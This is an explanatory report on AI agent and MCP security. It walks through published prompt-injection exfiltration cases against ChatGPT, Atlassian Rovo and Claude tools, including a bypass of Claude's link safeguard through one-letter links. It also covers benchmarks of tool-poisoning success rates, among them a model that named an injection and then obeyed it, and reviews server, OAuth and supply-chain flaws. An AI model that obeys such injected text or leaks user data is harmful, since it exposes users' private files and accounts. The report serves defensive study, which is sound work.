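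Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). In September, Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported ZombieAgent, a technique that got around the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub among the services whose data ZombieAgent could leak. OpenAI fixed that flaw in mid-December.

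### Two cases from the summer of 2026

Rovo is the AI agent in Atlassian's products, which include Jira, a tracker for tasks and bugs, and Confluence, a system for shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who finds a guide to managing a backlog of tasks, uploads it to Rovo and asks the agent to organise their Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and open the address. Rovo doesn't ask for approval. It also suggests how to organise the tickets, and a user who reopens the chat later finds those suggestions but no evidence of the attack.

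The instructions came from an uploaded file, but PromptArmor, a security company, notes that they could also have come from a customer's support ticket or a third-party connector.

The attack worked even when an organisation's administrator had turned off web search in Rovo. That setting did not disable the tool that opens search results, so the agent could still contact outside sites. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the company but, PromptArmor says, sent nothing further in more than two months of follow-ups. PromptArmor then published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable.

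Anthropic had already guarded Claude's web tool against this sort of leak, but in July 2026 a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a way around the safeguard, as Willison explains in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The tool opened only addresses that were typed by the user, returned by a search, or linked from a page it had already opened, so the model could not make up an address that contained stolen data. Paul built a site that offered one link per letter and got the model to spell out facts about the user by following links in order. He obtained a name, a home city and an employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

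All of these are researchers' demonstrations, not evidence of attacks on real victims. In September 2026, Cross wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that nobody had reported a confirmed real-world use of GitLost. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a real victim might never have known there was anything to report. A company whose data left through OpenAI's servers would have found no trace of it in its own network logs, and a Rovo user would have found no trace of an attack in the chat.

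The demonstrations also provide little evidence of how often an attack works. Most of those who discovered the attacks sell security products, and they could adjust their wording until it succeeded. The demonstrations do show that the route exists in products from several of the largest software companies, and that each company's safeguards left at least one path open.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

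Willison had proposed a general explanation before several of these attacks became public. In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal a user's data when an agent combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker

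In the GitHub attack, a single server gave the agent all three abilities: reading public issues, reading private repositories and opening public pull requests. If the agent had lacked any one of them, the theft would have failed. The same is true of the Supabase scenario, in which one server read the tickets, queried the private tables and wrote the reply.

Supabase's summary of the three conditions is looser than Willison's. It lists a model that understands natural language, the ability to call tools, and access to private data. Nearly every useful agent meets that description, including one that never reads text from strangers, so the list gives developers little idea of what to remove. Willison's version is more useful because it distinguishes exposed agents from harmless ones.

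His conditions cover only data theft. An agent that meets only two of the three is safe from this kind of theft but not from prompt injection in general. For example, an agent that can't send data out can still delete files or mislead its user if it obeys an injected instruction.

The third condition, a way to send data out, is the hardest to recognise. Willison regards the possible routes as almost limitless, since any tool that can request a web page, load an image or even show the user a link might carry data. The cases support him, with data leaving through a pull request, a public comment, a support ticket, an image address and a series of one-letter links. A designer could easily have failed to see any of these features as a means of sending data.

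Lists of approved destinations have a related weakness, because an attacker may be able to read data sent to a domain the vendor trusts. Zenity's researchers used an Azure address that OpenAI's check accepted. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agent, which Willison also describes, researchers registered an expired domain from which the product still allowed images. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, restricted outgoing traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account through that domain.

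Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the earlier attacks that Willison had collected by June 2025, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. They could do this because each attack happened within a product they controlled. Willison objects that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor can fix the combination.

### Twelve paths through seven integrations

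Suppose a company connects seven integrations to its assistant. To keep the arithmetic simple, each one does a single job.

| Reads private data | Brings in outside text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff files | Web pages | Outgoing mail |
| Customer records | Support tickets | Chat with outside partners |
| | Public bug reports | |

An attack needs one integration from each column. For example, an attacker could write a support ticket with instructions for the model to look up customer records and email them to a stranger. There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible attack paths. If the company adds another integration that can send data out, such as a tool that invites people to meetings, the number rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

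No single integration in the table meets all three of Willison's conditions, so a reviewer who examined each one separately could reasonably approve all of them. Suppose the company connects the two senders last. The first five integrations create no complete path, because none of them can send data out. The sixth, outgoing mail, creates six paths, although it can't read private data and doesn't bring in anyone else's text. A review of the mail tool alone would miss these paths, because the risk comes from the five integrations the company has already approved.

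Real integrations often do several jobs. An ordinary mail connector reads private messages, brings in text from strangers and sends mail, so it belongs in all three columns. If the company added one to the original seven, the number of paths would rise from 12 to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36, including one that uses only the mail connector.

The host's own features can also send data out. In Zenity's attack, the data left through ChatGPT's built-in image display, not through an integration the user had connected. If the company's assistant displays images from outside addresses, it has a third sender and 18 paths before anyone adds the meeting tool. Even if the company disconnected its other two senders, six paths would remain.

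The number of paths does not give the probability of an attack, because some paths may be useless to an attacker, for instance if the chat tool can reach only one trusted partner, and a model may refuse to follow others. But the attacker needs only one path that works, and counting the paths shows which removals help most. Disconnecting the public bug reports would reduce the original 12 paths to 8. Removing every way to send data out, including those built into the host, would reduce them to zero, and some product designs deliberately remove one of the three conditions in this way. To make either change, the company needs someone to have a list of everything connected to the assistant, which a user who adds connectors one at a time may never have seen.

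## How often do injected instructions succeed against current models and products?

Published success rates for injected instructions range from zero to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counts as a success. Some researchers count a tool call as soon as the model writes it, even if it never runs, while others check whether data has left the machine. AI companies often report success rates for attackers who get many attempts. Many of the published rates are for models from 2025 or earlier.

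The best measurement of tool poisoning so far comes from Shaikh and Montaruli, who ran their tests from 22 to 24 July 2026 with tools that actually executed.

### A planted secret and a server that logs what arrives

The researchers combined 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, which makes 9,720 combinations. One of the twelve was OpenAI's plain programming interface, which puts no framework between the model and the tools and so served as a baseline. Each test worked like this:

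1. The researchers put a file containing a made-up secret in a folder that the agent could read.
2. They connected the agent to an honest server with five tools, three for handling files and two for sending and fetching data over the web.
3. They also connected it to a malicious server that carried one of the 45 attacks. The usual aim was to make the agent send the secret to a web address that the researchers controlled.
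4. They gave the agent an ordinary task and let it work.
5. They searched every tool call the agent had sent for the secret or the address. They also checked the log of the server at that address, known as a canary server because it exists only to show that something has got out.

A combination counted as vulnerable if either check found something. A call that the model wrote but the framework never sent did not count. The researchers also read 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed one, to check the automatic verdicts.

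Some combinations produced an error, and others could not run, mostly because four of the frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. Of the 9,215 combinations that were scored, 2,113 (22.9%) were vulnerable. Counting all the errors as resistant would lower this figure to 22.4%, and counting them all as vulnerable would raise it to 24.9%.

### What the 22.9% contains

The agent gave away the secret in far fewer than 22.9% of the tests.

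| What the agent did | Combinations | Share of 9,215 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the secret to the canary server | 255 | 2.8% |
| Contacted the canary server without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| Put the canary's address in a call to the malicious server's own tool | 1,067 | 11.6% |
| Read the planted file but sent nothing over the network | 290 | 3.1% |
| Used a tool that the scenario had put off limits | 14 | 0.2% |
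| Resisted | 7,102 | 77.1% |

Only 742 combinations, about 8%, produced any traffic to the canary server, and about a third of those carried the secret.

But 2.8% probably understates the risk of theft. In the 1,067 combinations in the third row, the agent called a tool such as `send_data` on the malicious server. The researchers had built these tools as stubs that recorded the call and returned a canned reply, so nothing could have reached the canary. A real attacker would own that server and receive whatever the call contained. The published breakdown does not separate the calls that contained the secret from those that contained only the address. If all of them contained the secret, the theft rate would be about 14%, so the true rate in these tests is between 2.8% and 14%.

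The 22.9% figure measures how often the agent acted on the attacker's text, which is the failure a host most needs to know about. It does not measure how often thefts succeeded.

### Large differences between models

The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of framework. The table shows nine of the eighteen.

| Model | Vulnerable | Scored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
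| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks much better than its older ones, but twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral's newer Large 3 as against Large 2. A team therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the makers' safety training explains most of the variation, though they say differences in how models process text could also contribute.

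The provider's content filter blocked some requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model produced any output, and the study scored these as errors. Counting them as vulnerable would raise the rate from 0.4% to 13.5%, but 0.4% seems fairer because a blocked request is of no use to an attacker.

A model can resist an attack without explicitly refusing it. Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused in only 17 of the 453 combinations it resisted, so counting its refusals is a poor measure of how well it resists.

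In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model correctly described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a model can identify an injection and still act on it. Because the warning came before the call, a host that watched for such warnings could have stopped it, but none of the tested frameworks did.

### Two frameworks that did better by accident

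Injected instructions succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the twelve frameworks. One of the nine was the plain OpenAI interface, at 25.3%, so the other eight made little difference on average. None of the twelve had an intentional defence against poisoned tools, and the vendors that Shaikh and Montaruli contacted rejected all five of their reports.

The averages hide differences between frameworks on individual models. For a typical model, the gap between the best and worst of these nine frameworks was about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. A framework may therefore suit one model better than another, even though none of the nine was clearly safer across all the models.

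Pydantic AI's attack success rate was 16.6% because its ban on duplicate tool names ended 250 of its tests before the model received any input. In the remaining 492 tests, the attack succeeded 123 times (25%), about the same rate as for the other frameworks.

AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and its agents never contacted the canary server. The models still requested the malicious calls, but the part of AG2 that carries out tool calls rarely completed the final step of sending data out. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework, because connecting its tools differently would let the calls through. They also didn't measure how often agents finished their tasks without an attack. AG2 might block legitimate outgoing requests just as often, and its low rate would then partly reflect how little its agents can do.

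Among the frameworks, smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. In smolagents, the model writes Python code to call its tools and reads each tool's description as documentation inside the code. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models have learned to be suspicious of ordinary tool definitions, but that this training doesn't carry over to code.

Five frameworks, including LangChain and smolagents, either failed or dropped one of the definitions when two servers offered tools with the same name. To keep the tests running, the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version, which favoured the attacker. The rates for these five frameworks in the 14 scenarios with duplicate names therefore partly reflect this choice.

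### Forty-five published attacks

The overall rate also depends on which attacks the test included, and a different mix of scenarios could easily have produced an average of 15% or 35%. Attacks that steered the values the model puts into a tool call succeeded 51.9% of the time. Ordinary poisoned descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time, false claims of authority 3.3%, and instructions in invisible characters not once in 209 tests. A group of scenarios that combined German or Chinese text with a claim that the request was a compliance requirement succeeded in 66% of tests.

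All 45 scenarios are based on published techniques, and every model was tested with the same wording, so the results could understate how often real attacks succeed. A real attacker can write something new or adapt the text to one model. Developers may also have trained their models on similar attacks, so a low success rate could partly reflect familiarity with these techniques.

Each test also consisted of a single request, whereas people use coding agents for hours at a time, and few tests involved several agents working together. They measured only data theft, not damage to files or misleading answers. However, the tests ran automatically, with nobody to refuse a suspicious call, so a finished product with a good approval dialogue could do better than these figures suggest.

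The July tests also did not include the newest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the 18 model names did not refer to a fixed version, so the same test today might run on a different model.

### Why earlier benchmarks report higher rates

Three earlier studies report higher figures, with models that now belong to an earlier generation.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They added a poisoned tool to each server's list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it wrote. The average attack success rate over 20 model configurations was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

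These tests didn't execute any tool calls, so a success means that the model wrote the call the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, because that is harder to notice. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, whereas about half of the successes in Shaikh and Montaruli's study were calls to the malicious server's own tools. Wang and colleagues' criterion is therefore looser in one respect and stricter in another, so there's no simple way to convert one study's success rate into the other's.

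The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the test method matters. Attacks on it succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the July 2026 tests, where the tools actually ran. Running the tools is unlikely to make the same model twenty times safer. R1 may often have written calls that the frameworks could not carry out, but without a measure of its performance on harmless tasks, this is only a guess.

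Wang and colleagues also concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. In the Qwen3 family, switching on reasoning mode raised the attack success rate by 27.8 percentage points. Models rarely refused explicitly, and even the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so less than 3% of the time. The conclusion about capability was reasonable for the models of early 2025, but newer Claude models are both more capable and much more resistant. Mistral's models still fit the old pattern. Greater capability seems to make a model easier to exploit unless its maker trains it to resist injected instructions.

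Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 attacks on ten models for *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* and found an average success rate of 40.35%. They executed the tools and checked the agent's workspace afterwards, for instance to see whether sensitive data had changed. Shaikh and Montaruli write that earlier benchmarks measured only whether the model complied, which isn't true of MSB.

The higher average comes largely from the mix of attacks. The most successful type, at 76.5%, was a tool that requested information it didn't need, such as the model's name. Revealing that name is a much less serious failure than sending someone a private key. For this type and several others, the agent also had no legitimate tool to use instead. The attack closest to ordinary tool poisoning, an instruction added to a tool's description, succeeded 20.2% of the time, close to the 22.9% in the 2026 study.

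Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's resistance to injected instructions can depend on where they appear. GPT-5 obeyed 48.9% of the instructions in tool descriptions but only 0.3% of those in tool results that were written to look as if they came from the user. OpenAI may have trained it to distrust what tools return, and it is harder to train a model to distrust tool descriptions.

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of the three figures, 84.2%, for GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model. The rate for Qwen3-8b with reasoning switched off was 7.4%. The researchers used software to revise each poisoned description over several rounds to make it more effective, then tested the results on 12 model configurations, all from 2025 or earlier.

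The revised descriptions beat handwritten attacks by more than 10 percentage points in 8 of the 12 configurations, so tests with a fixed set of wordings probably underestimate a persistent attacker. This improvement is more informative than the peak success rate, but its size is less certain. Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 48.2% for handwritten attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, while Wang and colleagues had reported between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same kind of attack on the same model. Since results from the same benchmark can differ this much, small differences between studies mean little.

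### Finished products instead of frameworks

Users typically run products such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, which have their own dialogs and restrictions, rather than bare frameworks. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues ran four tests on seven such products, including the file-reading test. In the other three, the poisoned tool was meant to make the agent log the user's activity, create a phishing link, or download and run a script. The researchers rated 5 of the 28 results as unsafe, 7 as partly safe and 16 as safe. Cursor was unsafe in all four tests, and Cline was unsafe in one, where it ran the script.

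There were too few tests to give a precise percentage. Some of the ratings also have little to do with resisting an attack. The researchers say Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from phishing links because a terminal can't display a link with a hidden destination.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. This seems to contradict Shaikh and Montaruli, but the two studies varied different things. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most of the products, so they had little chance to see differences between models. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a wide range of models, but in frameworks that lacked most of the protections found in finished products. Testing a range of current models in a range of current products would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

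### What the AI companies report

AI companies now publish the success rates of injected instructions in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These rates mostly cover instructions placed in the material an agent works with, such as web pages, files and tool results, rather than in tool descriptions. They depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison table from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within 15 attempts.

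| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older one that had become too easy for Claude models. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it helped design a test on which its own models came first. The government bodies' involvement reduces this concern, and Anthropic's newest models also came first in Shaikh and Montaruli's independent tests.

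TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own test figures from an update of 3 August. Attacks hidden in content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, two other versions of the same model. Sol, the most capable of the three, was therefore the most vulnerable, whereas in Anthropic's comparison it was the most resistant. The ranking of closely related models evidently depends on who writes the attacks.

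Direct attacks, in which the injected text came from the user's side of the conversation, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, roughly one seventy-fifth of the rate for hidden attacks. Much of Sol's remaining weakness is therefore to attacks in text that integrations bring in.

Rates vary widely even for a single model. In the tests above, Opus 4.8's rate was 0.5% for a single attempt in Anthropic's benchmark and 1.5% in the tool-poisoning study. But VentureBeat reports from the Opus 4.8 card that an attacker who could adapt succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was writing code, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The spread was even wider for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports from that model's earlier card that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of first attempts succeeded against an agent that operated a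 computer through its screen. A buyer assessing a product's safety needs the rate for the kind of work the agent will do.

The lowest published success rate is in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets on the web, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, and attackers will look for cases that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

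### One hundred exposures

Even a low success rate per exposure can produce a high overall risk if an agent often meets hostile text. If each exposure has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* exposures succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1.5%, the rate for Opus 4.8 in the tool-poisoning study, the chance over 100 exposures is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. At Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4%, it is about 33%.

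These figures assume that each exposure is independent, but the evidence suggests otherwise. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole set of tests twice, and 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result both times. If every attack on a given model had the same chance of success, equal to that model's overall rate in the study, the two runs would have agreed only about 70% of the time. The result of a test therefore depends mainly on the wording, the model and the framework, and less on chance.

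If luck played no part, an agent that met the same text 100 times would either resist every time or fail every time, and the risk over 100 exposures would still be 1.5%. The real risk lies between 1.5% and 78%, depending on how much the texts differ from one another. For the most resistant models, the second run doesn't narrow this range much, because two independent runs at a rate of 1.5% would agree about 97% of the time anyway.

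Some of the system cards give rates for both a single attempt and many attempts, which allows a separate check. The figures for Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
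| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

In every row, the measured rate is lower than the rate calculated by treating attempts as independent, so the simple formula overstates the danger. The gap is small for a few attempts and widens with more, presumably because the attack fails in some scenarios however often it is repeated. The measured rate still climbs steeply, and additional safeguards only reduced it to 57.1% in the last row.

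An ordinary user's risk depends on whether their agent keeps reading the same text or keeps reading new ones. If they have installed one server with a poisoned description, the same text loads in every session, and an injection that fails on the first day will probably keep failing until the text or the model changes. If their agent reads mail from hundreds of strangers, the risk grows with each new text.

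An attacker benefits from the same consistency. Anyone can set up a popular model and framework at home, try a few dozen wordings and discard the ones that fail. One that works will probably also work on other people's machines with the same set-up. The 1.5% success rate against Opus 4.8 is for a published attack picked at random, whereas an attacker who tests first would use one that has already worked.

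## What can an integration do without persuading the model?

Even if a model refused every injected instruction, its user would still be exposed, because an integration is also ordinary software. Its code can contain bugs, and it often has network access and credentials for someone's account. An attacker who exploits a bug in a server, or steals the tokens it holds, may not need the model. The success rates in system cards don't cover these attacks, since they measure how a model responds to text.

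In the simplest case, a fake server carries malware that runs as soon as the user starts the server. Legitimate software has also given attackers much the same access.

### Starting a server means running a command

For each local server, the host's configuration specifies a command and its arguments, such as the Python interpreter and the server's file. The protocol's official software development kit (SDK) runs that command and then tries to exchange MCP messages with the process it started.

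In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that the SDK runs the command even if it doesn't start a server. In that case the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who controls the configuration can therefore run any program on that machine with the host's permissions. The researchers found this in the SDKs for every supported language. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic told OX Security that this was expected behaviour.

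On a personal laptop this often makes no difference, because someone who can edit the configuration could usually run the command anyway. It becomes dangerous when a product accepts configuration from strangers. Langflow, an agent-building tool, let users add MCP servers on a settings page, and OX Security found more than 915 copies of it on the open internet. Anyone could get a session token from one of these copies without logging in, then submit a configuration with a command of their choice and take over the machine without involving a model.

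Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only remote servers in its interface, but its backend also accepted local ones. Using an ordinary account, the researchers changed the server type in a test request and ran a command on Letta's production machines. Flowise, another agent builder, allowed only certain commands to guard against this. One of them was a launcher that can start other programs, so the researchers got past the restriction in a single step. They suggest that developers write a list of complete commands in advance and let users choose from it.

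The attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, did involve persuading a model. Hidden instructions from a website made the agent edit its own MCP configuration, and the new entry ran immediately. OX Security says this requires no user interaction, but in its account the victim first visits the attacker's site and copies a prompt from it.

OX Security estimates that up to 200,000 server instances are vulnerable. An attacker could probably exploit far fewer, since the command is harmless unless an outsider can influence the configuration. The company's tests on real products are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, and they list ten affected products, only three of which had a patch at publication.

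Two flaws from 2025 gave outsiders the same power through other programs. The first, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, a small program that lets a host built for local servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it tells the client where to find the sign-in page. The security company JFrog found that mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system without checking it, so a malicious server could send an address that ran as a command. The server's operator could gain access to the user's machine before the model read any tool descriptions.

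The second, CVE-2025-49596, was in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers. Part of it runs on the developer's computer and started servers on request without checking where the requests came from, so a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could send it a command. Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote and version 0.14.1 of the Inspector fixed these flaws.

### Bugs in the server's code

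Anthropic also publishes a Git server, which lets a model read and change code repositories. In January 2026 the security company Cyata described three flaws in it, which Anthropic had fixed by the end of 2025. A tool for creating repositories accepted any folder on the machine (CVE-2025-68143). Two other tools passed their arguments to Git unchecked (CVE-2025-68144). The server also had a setting that was supposed to confine it to one repository, but it didn't check that later calls stayed inside that repository (CVE-2025-68145).

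Failing to check arguments is a small coding error, but it can give an attacker access to files. For example, the model might ask the server to compare two versions of some code and supply a branch name. Git treats a word that begins with a dash as an option, and one of its options writes the result to a file. If the model supplies that option instead of a branch name, Git overwrites the file.

Cyata also used these flaws to run code, with the help of a separate server for reading and writing files. A repository's settings can name a program for Git to run whenever someone adds a file. Although neither server has a tool for running programs, an attacker could have the Git server create a repository, have the file server write its settings, and then wait for someone to add a file.

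These attacks still needed the model to pass on values the attacker had supplied, perhaps in a project's README file. But passing on an odd branch name looks less suspicious than emailing a private key to a stranger, so a model trained to refuse obvious theft may still do it.

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) searched 39,884 open-source server repositories for this kind of bug. Their software traces each tool's parameters through the code to see whether a value can reach a dangerous operation unchecked. It then writes ordinary-language requests for an agent and revises them until the agent triggers the bug. The researchers confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws this way, including one in bytebot, a popular agent that operates a computer. A crafted file path let an attacker run commands in bytebot with full administrator rights, but only inside a container.

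The rate of one confirmed flaw for every 376 repositories is a minimum. The researchers looked for only three types of bug, in servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and excluded login and configuration errors. They also excluded tools that are meant to run commands, although an attacker who can reach such a tool can use it without exploiting a bug.

Akamai, a network and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-assisted tool and reported flaws in three, all of which connect assistants to databases.

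The server for Apache Doris had the most elaborate protection. It checked each user's identity, assigned a clearance level and inspected every query. But it added the database name to the front of the query without checking the name, so an attacker could put commands there. The inspection missed them because it covered only the first part of the query. Apache released a patch in December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the flaw.

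StarTree's server for Apache Pinot could accept requests over the network without a login. Its only check was that a query began with `SELECT`, the database command for reading data, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. Akamai warns of a full takeover of the database but describes only unrestricted reading. StarTree added a login option two weeks after Akamai contacted it, but the weak check remained.

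The third server, for Alibaba's database service, let anyone who could reach it look up how tables were organised. That information helps an attacker plan but doesn't necessarily expose customers' records. Alibaba decided not to fix the flaw.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. Three out of 300 is weak support for that, although an automated review can miss a lot. The Doris case is the most instructive because the developers had clearly thought about security and still left one parameter unchecked.

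### Tokens and what they open

A server that acts on someone's account needs proof that the person agreed. The usual method is OAuth, a standard that lets users grant access without handing over their password:

1. The client sends the user's browser to a sign-in page run by an authorization server, the system that issues access tokens.
2. The user signs in and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's return address with a short-lived code.
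4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to its later requests.

A token's scopes limit what its holder may do, for example to reading one repository. Its audience is the service that should accept it. Someone who steals a token with narrow scopes can do little with it, but broad scopes may give them as much access as the password would.

Many remote servers handle two sets of tokens. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server for Notion, the note-taking service, which checks one token when a client connects and holds a second, issued by Notion, to act on the user's notes. Of the 119 servers the researchers tested, 81 worked this way.

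Some developers avoid the second sign-in by letting the server accept any token the client presents and forward that token to the service behind the server. This is called token passthrough, and the protocol forbids it. If the server doesn't check which service a token was issued for (its audience), a token stolen from an unrelated service may work on the server too. The service behind the server also can't identify the program making the request, so its logs may not help after a theft.

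A server that properly holds two sets of tokens faces a different risk, the OAuth form of the confused deputy. Zhou and colleagues found it in a server for managing databases. When a user signs in, this server has to keep track of where to send the authorization code. It stored the client's return address in data that passed through the user's browser and back. An attacker could start a login, replace the address with their own and send the link to a victim. The victim would sign in on the genuine page, and the service would return a valid code to the MCP server, which would forward it to the attacker. The attacker could use the code to take over the account.

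Seven of the 119 servers had this flaw. A server can avoid it by storing the return address and sending only a random reference to it through the browser.

A simpler weakness was far more common. Dynamic client registration lets a program unknown to an authorization server register itself and supply its own return address. In 114 of the 119 cases, anyone could anonymously register any address. An attacker could then send a victim a sign-in link that delivered the authorization code to the attacker. The victim still had to click the link and approve the request, but in 72 cases the approval page didn't show where the code would go.

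Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers with OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. They started from 2,428 such servers, kept only those that advertised open registration, and then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, such as those with strict corporate access rules. The servers they tested are about 5% of the total and probably not the most carefully guarded ones, so the result doesn't mean that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed.

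### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald is a German web host whose MCP server let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. In November 2026 the company disclosed that an attacker had used a flaw in that server to compromise 56 customer projects.

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) relays the timeline from Mittwald's incident report. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October and behaved like an ordinary customer for several days. On 27 October he registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the server off.

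The attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. A session token shows that its holder has already logged in, so a thief can skip the password and any second factor. Anyone holding one of these tokens had the customer's full rights in Mittwald's control panel, including access to all the customer's projects. Mittwald found that the attacker had read no passwords, and it revoked all the tokens. Tokens limited to a single project would have limited the damage much more, particularly for web agencies, which manage many clients' sites from one account.

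Nothing in Mittwald's account suggests that the attacker had to manipulate a customer's assistant. The company believes he used AI tools himself, because some steps in its logs were only seconds apart. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that Mittwald offered no other evidence, and ordinary scripts are just as fast.

As of 13 November, Mittwald had not revealed what the flaw was, or whether it lay in its own code or in a shared MCP library, according to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026). A flaw in a shared library could affect other companies' servers. The attackers returned on the night before 12 November, this time through Mittwald's website, and the MCP server was still offline the next day.

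### Servers with no login

Mittwald's customers had to log in, but many remote MCP servers are open to anyone. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 7,973 live remote servers, and 3,233 of them (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% used a fixed token or key, and about 30% used OAuth.

The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure overstates how many servers expose something valuable. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The figure leaves out servers on private networks, which the search engines can't reach.

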